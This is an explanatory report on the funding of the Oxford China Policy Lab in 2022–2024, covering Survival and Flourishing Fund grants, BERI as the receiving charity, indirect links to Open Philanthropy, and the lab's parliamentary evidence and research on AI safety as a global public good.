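# Open Philanthropy and the funding of the Oxford China Policy Lab, 2022–2024

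## The lab, Open Philanthropy and the charity between donors and the lab

Two outside donors are on record as funding the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL) in 2022–2024: Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian investor who co-founded Skype, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit working on risks from advanced technology. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended these grants, and its public list of them does not include Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of work on AI governance, among the donors. Open Philanthropy did, however, support the US charity that accepted the grants for the lab.

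### The lab

OCPL is a non-partisan group of Oxford researchers who work on the risks of US–China competition, especially those involving AI. Kayla Blomquist and Scott Singer founded it and then directed it together.

Blomquist, a former US diplomat, spent four years in the US Mission to China, where she specialised in human rights and the governance of emerging technologies, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kayla Blomquist*. She took a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute, a university department that studies the internet and society, and stayed on for a doctorate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Kayla Blomquist* lists a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation with Oxford roots. Singer, a doctoral researcher in international relations at Balliol College, had worked for the State Department and the US Senate, according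 to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Scott Singer*. Both are professionally fluent in Mandarin.

The lab's founding date is less clear than the identity of its founders. SFF lists a first, small grant to the lab in its round for the second half of 2022, so the lab existed by the end of that year, and probably a little earlier, since the application came before the grant.

Its early home was the Balliol Interdisciplinary Institute, part of Balliol College. The lab's two directors gave written evidence to Parliament with Sam Hogg of Beijing to Britain. Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations described the lab at the time as "based out of" the institute in *Evidence on ‘boosting UK-China capabilities’ published by UK Foreign Affairs Committee*. The Oxford Policy Engagement Network, which links academics with policymakers, paid for that one project, so outside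 donors did not fund all of the lab's work.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a short statement of the lab's purpose with its grant. *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023) says the lab's overarching goal is to reduce the chance of "global risk associated with US-China great power competition", with a particular focus on AI and other emerging technologies.

Other descriptions of the lab have a different emphasis. In *Scott Singer*, a profile from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, Singer writes of "structural risks for third countries". These are dangers to countries caught between Washington and Beijing that can arise from states' circumstances without anyone intending them. The University of Oxford China Centre's *Scott Singer* describes the lab as doing academic and policy research on the effects of US–China relations around the world, without mentioning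 AI. It gives Singer's thesis topic as the targeting of civilians, whereas the department's profile gives it as emerging technology and public opinion. Neither profile is dated, but the China Centre's looks older. If it is, the lab began with US–China relations in general and made AI central before December 2023, when FLI published its statement. Nothing in these sources suggests that donors prompted the change.

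The lab's legal relation to the university is less clear. FLI calls it a group of researchers and Singer calls it a hub. The London Futurists podcast, introducing an interview with Blomquist in *The puzzle pieces that can defuse the US-China AI race dynamic*, repeats the lab's description of itself as a global community of researchers at Oxford. None of them calls it a department, a company or a registered charity. It did operate inside the university. The page *Oxford China Policy Lab* on OxTalks, the university's events calendar, lists it as the organiser of a talk on UK–China relations in a seminar room of the Manor Road Building in February 2024.

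The grant lists offer a better clue, and they suggest that OCPL was outside the university's own system for accepting gifts. When SFF recommended a grant for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in 2025, the formal recipient was the University of Oxford Development Trust Fund. OCPL's grants that year, and in every earlier round where the lab appears, went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity.

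That reading could still be wrong, because groups that are clearly part of universities use BERI too. In 2021 SFF recommended a grant for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with BERI as the recipient. The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory received its SFF grant through the university in 2023 and through BERI in 2026. OCPL was an Oxford-based research group, and a US charity received its outside grants. Public descriptions don't make clear what legal form the group itself had, if any.

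### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy was a US grantmaker that looked for causes where money would do unusual amounts of good and advised very rich donors on where to give. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The partnership became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

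Most of Open Philanthropy's funding has always come from Tuna and Moskovitz. They have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, and Coefficient Giving (2025), as Open Philanthropy is now called, reports that they have given over $4 billion with its help. Other donors came in late, giving over $100 million on its advice in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, this money went mostly to global health. An Open Philanthropy grant for AI governance in 2022–2024 therefore very likely came from Good Ventures.

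On its grant pages, Open Philanthropy almost always describes itself as recommending grants rather than giving them, because its staff investigate and advise on grants while the donor supplies the money. On one page, for example, it "recommended a gift" of £323,646 to the University of Oxford for research on the global politics of advanced AI under Professor Allan Dafoe. Open Philanthropy stayed separate from Good Ventures even as the two grew closer, because it wanted to be free to advise other donors once it had the capacity.

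Coefficient Giving chooses causes based on how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how much additional funding could achieve. In global health, it can compare grants by estimated benefit per dollar. It acknowledges that such estimates are less useful for causes like preventing a global catastrophe, where its staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. The benefits of funding a China policy group would also be harder to measure.

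A grant to OCPL could plausibly have come under either of two Open Philanthropy focus areas, because OCPL does research on AI governance and also trains people. The first, "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", covered technical research and governance, including the gift for Dafoe's work. The second, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, supports the people and groups who might work on such dangers. For example, just after the period, Open Philanthropy recommended money for the Oxford AI Safety Initiative to pay for access to a shared office, according to Longterm Wiki's *Oxford AI Safety Initiative*, a copy of a grant entry.

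On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can pay into. Grants from 2022–2024 now appear under both names.

Not all of Moskovitz's giving appears under the name of Open Philanthropy or its successor, Coefficient Giving. SFF lists him personally, alongside Tallinn, as a source of a 2026 grant to OCPL, and the entry does not mention Coefficient Giving. The grant came two years after the period covered here, but it is a reason to distinguish the donor from the adviser when reading these lists, since money from one of Open Philanthropy's main backers is not necessarily an Open Philanthropy grant.

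### How the money travels

US foundations can easily pay a registered US charity, but a grant to an informal group abroad, such as a handful of researchers at a foreign university, requires extra legal checks. The university can accept the gift, but its own rules on purchasing and hiring then apply. Donors usually avoid these problems by using a receiving charity, a registered charity that accepts the grant on behalf of a group that cannot easily take it itself.

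BERI does this for many groups working on existential risk, or threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017 and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It mainly gives free help to university researchers. In *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, the charity offers to buy equipment, software and food, provide an Uber account for travel and hire experts for research support, all of which it describes as difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels. It says it has provided more than $6 million in support for projects at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere.

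OCPL's route began at SFF, which organises rounds in which appointed recommenders advise donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the round for the second half of that year, in which six recommenders advised two funders, Tallinn and FLI. Each recommender entered a function for every applicant, stating how valuable further money would be to that applicant. An algorithm then took the recommenders in turn, allocating money for each according to that person's functions. The recommenders met, argued and revised their numbers. Tallinn and FLI set how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts.

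SFF designed this procedure to favour applicants that excite at least one recommender over those that everybody finds acceptable. A grant to OCPL therefore shows that at least one recommender thought well of the lab, but not necessarily that most did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes the next year's round, which used the same basic method with twelve recommenders, three parallel tracks and Tallinn as the only funder.

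After the decision, the funder pays the receiving charity. SFF's table keeps the roles apart: one column for the source of the money, one for the organisation it is meant for, one for the receiving charity, and one for the purpose, which in this case is general support of the Oxford China Policy Lab. BERI then has the money and the lab has the use of it. (Strictly, the table records recommendations. SFF warned in 2024 that a few might fall through if the paperwork proved too difficult.)

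Because SFF fills in all those columns, anyone can find OCPL in its list. Other donors' lists have less room for the distinction, so whether a small group's name appears depends on how the donor framed the grant. If the donor earmarks money for one group, the entry normally names it. Open Philanthropy did this for another Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute. Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute* lists a grant to the institute "via Americans for Oxford", which names both the group and the intermediary.

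A grant entry does not name the lab when the donor supports the charity's programme as a whole and lets the charity choose the groups. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 for BERI's university collaboration programme, to enlarge its 2024 cohort. The copy of that entry in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* names no groups, so a search for "Oxford China Policy Lab" would miss it whether or not the lab benefited.

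That probably isn't very significant. BERI was already the receiving charity for OCPL in 2022, a year before the grant, and the grant was meant to make room for additional groups. When Open Philanthropy wanted BERI to spend money on something specific, it named the project, as it did in February 2024 with a larger grant for AI standards and risk management, which appears in another Longterm Wiki entry on the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. If Open Philanthropy had earmarked money for OCPL, one would expect the earlier grant's entry to name the lab.

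Open Philanthropy did, however, fund BERI more broadly. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's figures, BERI had received over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $7 million from Tallinn, over $1.6 million from SFF and around $5 million from others, so roughly a fifth came from Open Philanthropy. That money helped to build the organisation that later handled OCPL's grants, but the link is indirect and fairly weak. The whole sum predates or barely overlaps with the lab's first listed grant, and the figures don't link any of it to work on China.

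## What the grant records show

OCPL does not appear in the records of Open Philanthropy's grants to the University of Oxford, BERI or the Centre for the Governance of AI, where one would most expect to find it. A large direct grant (one whose published entry names OCPL as the recipient or the purpose) is therefore unlikely in 2022–2024. It can't be ruled out, because these three recipients account for only a few dozen of the more than 2,600 entries in Open Philanthropy's database.

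The only grants to OCPL on record came through SFF, and those for 2022–2024 total $482,000.

### Where a direct grant would appear

On 17 November 2025, the day before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy listed twelve grants to the University of Oxford, worth about $18.3 million. About half of the money was for work on malaria. Four grants, totaling $6.7 million, were for AI: a governance initiative, a cybersecurity project, an attempt to replicate research on large language models, and work on global politics led by Allan Dafoe. The smallest AI grant was $264,666, but the list includes a grant of $26,086 for one doctoral student, so a grant of the size OCPL usually received would not have been too small to include.

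The Oxford list is weaker evidence than it looks, because OCPL's known donors all paid BERI rather than the university. Open Philanthropy used the same route for another Oxford group in October 2024, when it recommended $35,000 to BERI for research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The twelve grants on the list don't include that one or the grant to the Global Priorities Institute that went through Americans for Oxford.

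It makes more sense to look under BERI. Open Philanthropy recommended at least ten grants to the charity in 2022–2024, worth about $5.4 million.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley | $1,126,160 |
| April 2022 | SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers | $1,008,127 |
| April 2022 | AI standards | $210,000 |
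| April 2022 | Collaboration with the AI researcher David Krueger | $40,000 |
| June 2022 | Research on aligning language models | $30,000 |
| November 2022 | Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars, the same training programme | $2,047,268 |
| November 2022 | General support | $100,000 |
| October 2023 | University collaboration programme | $70,000 |
| February 2024 | AI risk management frameworks and standards | $713,000 |
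| October 2024 | Research at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $35,000 |

Eight of these grants are for a specific project, person or group, even when the sum is as small as $30,000. The Oxford Martin grant is the closest comparison. It was a small sum, made through BERI for an Oxford group working on AI governance, and the published text names the group. The text of a grant for OCPL would presumably name the lab too. There may be other grants to BERI, particularly from 2023, and one of those could be for the lab.

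Third-party indexes add a little. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Oxford China Policy Lab* is a copy of SFF's first grant to the lab. The site also copies Coefficient Giving's grants, but the OCPL entries that web searches bring up there all come from SFF. (Its date for the first grant, July 2022, seems to be just the start of the half-year in which the round took place, so it's no help in dating the lab.)

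A search by recipient would miss some kinds of support. Open Philanthropy sometimes groups payments to individuals in one entry without naming them, as it did in February 2022 with $113,372 for people working or studying in AI. It also gives money to other funds to pass on, including $7.8 million to Effective Altruism Funds in the same month. If one of those funds had then supported OCPL, Open Philanthropy's database would include only the grant to the fund. Nothing connects either grant to the lab or its founders. A donor can also publish an entry late or not at all.

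The *Transparency* page of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) links to its annual reports and its 990 filings, the yearly returns that US charities make to the tax authorities. These could show how much BERI spent on a collaboration, but they are less likely to show whose money it was, because the public version of a 990 normally omits donors' names. A list of donors from OCPL itself would be better evidence than any of these records.

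### The grants on record

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has OCPL in three rounds from the period and in two later ones.

| SFF round | Donor | Amount | Matching pledge on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | Jaan Tallinn | $10,000 | none |
| Second half of 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $252,000 | none |
| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,000 | none |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $219,000 | none |
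| Total, 2022–2024 | | $482,000 | none |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $480,000 | $239,000 |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $149,000 | $206,000 |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $1,246,000 | none |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed about $10 million in the round that included OCPL's first grant, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. OCPL received 0.1% of that total.

The lab's largest grant of the period was $252,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in SFF's 2023 round. FLI supported only four applicants in that round, and about a sixth of its money went to OCPL. The other three, AI Impacts, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and The Future Society, were all older organisations. FLI's website and SFF's records give the same figure for the grant.

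FLI supplied slightly more than half of the $482,000, and Tallinn supplied the rest. The two donors aren't entirely independent, because Tallinn co-founded FLI and gave it $377,000 through SFF in 2020.

All of these grants were for general support, meaning the lab could decide how to spend them. No donor on the list paid for a particular paper, event or fellowship, so there is no way to match a grant to a result.

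The true total may be slightly higher than $482,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes "speculation grants", which are early payments to applicants while a round is still going on. Under SFF's rules, an early grant larger than the final recommendation replaces it. In 2023 SFF awarded OCPL a speculation grant of $13,645, listed in the column for Tallinn's money, where the final recommendation was only $1,000. On the most natural reading, OCPL was due $265,645 from that round and $494,645 over the three years.

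SFF's main list still includes the $1,000 because it is a list of recommendations. It likewise includes $223,000 for an MIT research group to which Tallinn had already given $1 million.

### How SFF arrived at $219,000

The 2024 grant illustrates the procedure well because SFF published its parts. SFF split that year's twelve recommenders into a main track of six and two tracks of three, called Fairness and Freedom. A recommender normally values further money for an applicant less as the amount rises.

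In an invented example, a recommender values the first $50,000 for a policy lab at 10 points per dollar, anything more at 4, and money for a rival at a steady 6. The algorithm would put $50,000 of that recommender's budget into the lab and then switch to the rival. If the 4 were a 7, it would keep funding the lab. Much of the argument between recommenders is therefore about how much money an applicant can receive before additional dollars become less valuable, not just about whether the applicant is good.

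For OCPL, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published these results:

- Main track: $81,000
- Freedom track: $0
- Fairness track: $109,000
- Synthetic mean recommender: $29,000

For the last of these, SFF averaged the twelve recommenders' functions with equal weight and ran the algorithm on the average as though it were one more recommender with its own money. An applicant with a single enthusiastic supporter does less well under this method, because the other eleven recommenders' weaker support lowers the average.

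The four figures add up to $219,000, of which OCPL had received $10,000 early as a speculation grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) deducts an early grant from the final figure when the early grant is smaller, according to its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations*. That left $209,000 to pay.

In 2024 the speculation grant also qualified an application for consideration in all three tracks, which may be how a lab concerned with great power competition got half its money from the fairness track's recommenders. They gave OCPL nearly 5% of everything they allocated, while the main track gave it less than 1%. SFF's announcement doesn't give reasons for individual grants, but one guess is that Singer's interest in countries caught between Washington and Beijing appealed to them.

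The breakdown shows that at least two recommenders wanted to fund OCPL in 2024, since the main and fairness tracks had different members. The $29,000 from the average may reflect support from a few more. SFF also puts an asterisk beside a grant when a recommender wishes to disown it publicly, and OCPL's grants have none in any round from 2022 to 2025.

### The rounds after 2024

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) more than tripled its recommendation for the lab, to $719,000. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $351,000 from the main track, $230,000 from Freedom, $43,000 from Fairness and $96,000 from the synthetic mean, which add up to $720,000 because of rounding. The speculation grant was $100,000, ten times the previous year's.

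The most striking change was in the Freedom track, which had given OCPL nothing the year before. Its two publicly named members, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, were the same in both years. They and a third recommender had about $14 million to allocate in 2025, up from $3.3 million, which probably explains part of the change.

Of the $719,000, $239,000 was a matching pledge, a type of grant that SFF introduced that year. Tallinn would pay it only if OCPL raised money from other donors, at a set rate. At one to one, for example, the lab would have had to raise another $239,000 to collect the whole pledge. It's therefore safer to count only the other $480,000 as the grant. Applicants who accepted part of their money as a matching pledge got a boost in the algorithm, and SFF hoped this would make them less dependent on its own donors.

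Moskovitz's personal grant of $1,246,000 in the 2026 round is more than two and a half times the total on record for 2022–2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named Tallinn as the funder when it invited applications for that round and did not mention Moskovitz, so he may have joined later. We can't tell from his grant whether Open Philanthropy's staff had considered the lab three years earlier, or what they would have thought of it.

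### Indirect links

OCPL wrote on the EA Forum that BERI supported its research agenda. Although Open Philanthropy funded BERI, this statement doesn't establish that Open Philanthropy money reached the lab. BERI may have passed on the SFF grants, provided the purchasing and administrative help it gives all its collaborators, or contributed its own money. Only the last two could have drawn on Open Philanthropy's grants.

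The sums are also small. Of the $5.4 million in the table of BERI grants above, BERI could freely allocate the $100,000 for general support and, to some extent, the $70,000 for its university programme, but not the rest. Even if it had spent all of that on OCPL, which is very unlikely for a charity with dozens of collaborations, the amount would have been about a third of what the lab got through SFF. Tallinn also gave BERI $60,000 in the second half of 2023 and $126,000 in 2024 for general support. Once such gifts are in the same account, nobody can tell which donor's money paid for a particular expense, such as bookkeeping.

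Tallinn appears to be the donor most closely tied to BERI's history. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from him.

The founders' other jobs are a second possible link to Open Philanthropy. Blomquist held her fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Open Philanthropy, a major supporter of the centre, lists ten grants to it worth about $13 million, including $6.5 million of general support in 2023 and 2024. General support can pay for fellowships, so some of Blomquist's income as a fellow may well have come from Open Philanthropy.

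A fellowship pays a person to work at the centre. It may have helped OCPL by giving one of its directors time, contacts and a better reputation, which would matter to a small group run by doctoral students. But the centre chose its fellows, and nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy had the lab in mind when it funded the centre. Tallinn, who was already funding the lab, also gave the centre $121,000 through SFF in 2023, so it isn't clear whether the fellowship links the lab to Open Philanthropy or to him.

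The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is a similar case with a larger grant. Both of OCPL's founders have profiles on its site. Besides the $35,000 through BERI, Open Philanthropy gave the university $5,423,018 for an "Oxford AI Governance Initiative", presumably the same body. If the initiative paid either founder, Open Philanthropy probably contributed to the salary. However, affiliations with university programmes are often unpaid. The initiative and OCPL both appear as applicants only in SFF's 2025 recommendations, which list them separately, with $311,000 for the initiative and a larger amount for the lab.

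Open Philanthropy's AI staff probably knew about OCPL, because they had funded its receiving charity, a centre that employed one of its founders, and another Oxford group to which both founders had ties. The reason they apparently made no grant to the lab is unknown. They may have received no application, preferred larger institutions, or thought that the lab already had enough money. Donors in this field do take account of each other's grants. In 2023, for example, SFF waited for the decisions of Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with many of the same applicants, to avoid accidentally giving anyone too much.

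## What the lab produced

OCPL's output that can be dated to 2022–2024 is modest: a submission to Parliament on Britain's China expertise, a panel in Westminster, two seminars and the start of at least one fellowship. Its main research paper and two more parliamentary submissions by its staff came in 2025.

The timing of the grants may explain some of this. Nearly all of the lab's SFF money for the period came from rounds in the second half of 2023 or later, so some of it probably paid for work that appeared in 2025. There is no good evidence that the lab's work from either period changed government policy.

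| Date | Output | In whose name |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 or early 2023 | Evidence to Parliament on Britain's China expertise | OCPL and Beijing to Britain |
| 2023 | Westminster panel on UK–China relations | Listed on OCPL's website |
| February and May 2024 | Two seminars in Oxford | OCPL |
| December 2024 | Earliest dated start of a fellowship | OCPL |
| March 2025 | Evidence to Parliament on AI and soft power | Three OCPL staff, as individuals |
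| March 2025 | Paper on AI safety as a global public good | Sixteen authors, three of them from OCPL |
| By September 2025 | Evidence to Parliament on AI and science | Two OCPL staff |

### The fellowship

The fellowship trains people to work on US–China relations, AI and other emerging technologies. *Fellowship, Oxford China Policy Lab*, a listing for the 2026 cohort on the effective altruism movement's website, describes a part-time programme of three months for current Oxford graduate students and Oxford-affiliated researchers. Applications closed on 15 November 2025. Fellows receive training and mentoring, meet specialists in US–China and technology policy, and join a community of current and former fellows. The listing offers them chances to publish but doesn't set a particular piece of writing. It gives no stipend or cohort size. (The website used AI to write the listing, so some details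 may be slightly off.)

The CV of Ho Ting (Bosco) Hung, a master's student in international relations, is the fullest account of what a fellow did. He wrote about debates over AI safety and about China's AI capacity building, and attended roundtables at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London. He also lists a £1,000 research grant from the fellowship programme in December 2024. It isn't clear whether every fellow received one.

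Hung gives his dates as December 2024 to July 2025, more than twice the programme's advertised length. No published source explains the difference. The lab may have shortened the programme between his cohort and the 2026 one, or fellows may keep the title after the formal training while they finish their writing.

Tech Policy Press lists Ho Ting (Bosco) Hung with his OCPL title and published his article on AI safety in April 2025. In September, after his fellowship ended, he and Moritz von Knebel wrote in The Diplomat about why China exports AI infrastructure rather than semiconductors. The subject is close to his fellowship research, but his CV doesn't list the article as the lab's work.

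He then joined a programme for young people at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, took up AI governance research with a group at MIT, and began mentoring researchers on an AI safety project. A donor to a training programme would presumably be pleased, though Hung might well have followed the same path without OCPL. Before he started there, he already had an AI policy fellowship with a Berkeley student group and a research post at Oxford's Future Impact Group.

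The lab also attracted people from outside academic China studies. One of its research fellows, Shannon Hong, is a business student and former product manager at the AI company Scale AI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Shannon Hong*. Her position may be different from the three-month fellowship.

### Evidence to Parliament

Anyone can send written evidence to a parliamentary committee in Britain, and committees publish most of what they accept. Publication therefore shows that a submission was relevant, but not that MPs agreed with it or used it.

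OCPL's directors wrote its first submission with Sam Hogg for the Foreign Affairs Committee's inquiry into the government's update of its main foreign and defence strategy. Hogg's company, Beijing to Britain, sent weekly research notes on UK–China relations to officials, politicians and businesses. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2022) records a hearing in the same inquiry on 15 November 2022, so the submission dates from late 2022 or early 2023.

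The authors argued that Britain lacked the expertise to make informed decisions about China. Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations lists their four recommendations:

- Improve Mandarin skills and experience of living and working in China, from the bottom up.
- Build the capacity to devise and coordinate complex policies towards China.
- Carry out existing policies on export controls, research integrity and investment security more thoroughly, using the experts Britain already has and training more where there are gaps.
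- Set up a "China House" across government departments to centralise and coordinate all this.

The recommendations depend on one another. For example, an official checking whether a Chinese investor has military ties may need to read company records in Chinese. Another department may already employ someone who can, and a China House would make that person easier to find.

Because the Oxford Policy Engagement Network paid for it, the submission says little about what Tallinn's or FLI's money achieved.

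The authors also wanted Britain to address its security concerns without inflammatory rhetoric. The committee took a harder line and wanted the government to officially classify China as a threat, according to the South China Morning Post's *British MPs call for China to be officially deemed a ‘threat’*, although it warned against stronger language without a government commitment behind it.

By March 2025 Hogg had become the lab's head of policy engagement, and he, Blomquist and Singer sent Parliament evidence on soft power, the ability to get what you want by attraction rather than coercion or payment. The Carnegie Endowment later published a version of this evidence as *Soft Power* (Blomquist, Singer and Hogg, 2026), in which the three state that the views are their own and not the lab's official position.

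They argue that Britain has considerable soft power in AI. The government's AI Security Institute persuaded leading companies to commit to safety frameworks, and Britain got both the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI safety at its 2023 Bletchley Park summit. They want Britain to build on this by mediating between the two powers, training some diplomats as AI specialists and giving poorer countries simple tools for testing AI systems. They acknowledge that open research earns Britain goodwill but conflicts with protecting sensitive technology.

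Their evidence for Britain's influence is mixed. They count the institutes that other countries set up after Britain's, but some of those governments might have acted anyway. They also cite Chinese leaders' frequent praise for the Bletchley declaration, but praise is easy to give. At one point they rely on "OCPL research" about what makes soft power in AI successful, but they give no reference for it.

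The evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee came later that year. The lab's September 2025 newsletter, *How the UK can compete in AI, changing seasons & more*, summarises Blomquist and Hogg's argument that Britain's approach to AI gives it influence and leverage in science. The newsletter does not name the inquiry or a funder.

OCPL's evidence most likely went to the committee's inquiry into science diplomacy, since UK Parliament lists the role of science in British soft power among that inquiry's subjects. The committee received more than 50 written submissions and chose to focus on health and life sciences, quantum technology and space, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*. AI, the main subject of OCPL's evidence, was not one of those three areas.

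Blomquist and Hogg also published a letter in The Economist that September. They proposed that Britain export its expertise in checking AI systems and mediate between the AI superpowers. Both ideas had appeared in the March submission.

### Research on AI and US–China relations

Blomquist wrote on the EA Forum that the lab's early research agenda, which BERI supported, would cover how the risks of US–China competition and of AI interact. She expected to extend it into a "longtermist" agenda, concerned with humanity's long-term future, on other dangers of the rivalry, and hoped to hire a research assistant for that. It isn't clear whether the lab published either agenda.

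The lab's staff helped lead *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a substantial paper on international cooperation. The paper asks whether AI safety is a global public good, like a stable climate or the eradication of a disease, and whether treating it as one would help countries cooperate.

A public good is something nobody can be shut out of using, and one person's use leaves just as much for others. Everyone has a reason to let somebody else pay for it. Suppose a safety measure costs £5 million to develop and is worth £1 million to each of 20 countries. Together they would gain £20 million for £5 million, but a country that paid alone would lose £4 million, so each may wait for another to do it.

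This conceptual paper explains how climate stability, peace and pandemic prevention work as public goods, then compares four 2024 statements that apply the idea to AI. These came from a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice, a group of AI researchers and policy specialists at the UN General Assembly, a UN advisory body, and Chinese academic and government institutions. Participants in a December 2024 workshop suggested further versions of the idea, such as treating human control over important decisions as the good to protect.

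The authors found that the idea fits only in part. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of an AI catastrophe, but computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, and states can keep technical methods to themselves. States also have a reason to, because safety research often makes AI more capable. Better tools for seeing how a model works, for instance, could help people supervise it and also help them build riskier applications. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think rivals could share testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms more easily than research on aligning advanced systems with human aims.

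The cooperation needed also depends on the kind of safety work. Common testing standards require contributions from many countries. Monitoring is only as good as it is in the least careful country, since an accident there could harm everyone. But a breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended, has to happen only once. The United States or China could achieve it without the other's help, though the rest of the world would benefit only if the discoverer shared it.

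The paper also discusses political drawbacks. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems may find it easier to avoid blame. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their development, as many did in climate negotiations.

The paper ends with a long list of open questions for further research. One, which matters a great deal for the whole approach, is how far calling something a global public good has ever led countries to act together.

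Credit for the paper belongs only partly to OCPL. Its joint lead authors, Blomquist and Elisabeth Siegel, and Singer all list the lab as an affiliation, but they also belong to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The paper names the initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI as partner organisations, but not OCPL. The other authors include academics from Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities and Imane Bello of FLI, which has donated to the lab. For a group worried about US–China rivalry, getting Chinese and Western researchers to write a paper together may be useful in itself.

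### Events and work in other posts

The lab also held events on subjects other than AI. Besides Hogg's talk on UK–China relations in February 2024, OxTalks lists a seminar on China's nuclear strategy that May, with Samuel Seitz of Oxford and Nicola Leveringhaus of King's College London. The 2023 panel was probably an event at Parliament rather than a committee hearing, since the soft power submission refers to a "House of Lords session" with Blomquist and links to the lab's page about a Westminster panel.

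Singer, speaking as the lab's director, discussed China's AI ambitions in Lawfare's podcast *Scott Singer on AI and U.S.-China Relations*, which was online by September 2024. The appearance can reasonably be considered publicity for OCPL.

Members did other work for their other jobs, including some that the lab's newsletter promotes. Singer, for example, wrote for Carnegie that China was unlikely to spread AI through 90% of its economy by 2030. Blomquist was lead researcher for the Oxford China Briefing Book, a role the Oxford Internet Institute lists separately from her role at OCPL. According to the newsletter, experts' analysis is their own and does not represent the lab's views.

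### Evidence of influence

Hogg made the lab's most direct claim to influence in the September 2025 newsletter, where he wrote that his colleagues had briefed dozens of diplomats, officials and leaders in several countries over the previous year. That is plausible for a group with a former diplomat and a well-connected newsletter writer, but he didn't name the people briefed or describe anything they did differently afterwards.

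Some later British policy resembles the lab's recommendation on language and expertise. In June 2025 a minister told MPs that too few senior officials spoke Mandarin, according to Westminster Brief. The government had trained over 1,000 civil servants on China policy in the past year, and was introducing a China career track and a global China network in the Foreign Office. The lab, however, wanted a cross-departmental China House rather than a network inside one ministry.

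Many others were asking for the same things. The Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the UK's China Capabilities* (2024) calls the need for more China expertise "a rare point of agreement" in the British debate, so the government could easily have taken these steps without reading OCPL's submission. The government's review of relations with China doesn't help to show whether the submission had any influence because, as Chatham House points out, the government published too little for outsiders to judge what evidence it had considered.

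## Why Open Philanthropy wanted expertise on China and AI

From 2019 onwards, Open Philanthropy said it worried that rivalry between powerful states would make them careless with AI, and it funded experts who could advise governments on the problem. Its main statements on AI policy don't include a separate case for training China specialists, so that part of its reasoning is inferred from the people and projects it backed.

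### What Open Philanthropy said

Open Philanthropy explained its reasons most fully when it granted $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* dates the award to January 2019. It argued that national security and foreign policy officials often focus too much on technological superiority, since a country can be ahead of its rivals and still suffer an accident or provoke a reaction that leaves everyone less safe.

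Open Philanthropy considered arms races in which states rush AI systems into use without proper testing to be among the most important potential risks from advanced AI, along with "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks because it fears losing its weapons. For example, two states might each be building an AI system to warn of missile attacks, which takes a year to test properly. Either might skip the tests if it expects the other to do so. Both would then rely on untested systems, although both would have preferred to wait. Open Philanthropy thought that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make such risks much worse, and that well-advised policymakers could reduce them.

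Some of the people Open Philanthropy praised in the same explanation were China specialists, though its argument did not mention China. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at a CIA unit that works from public sources. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, had lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI.

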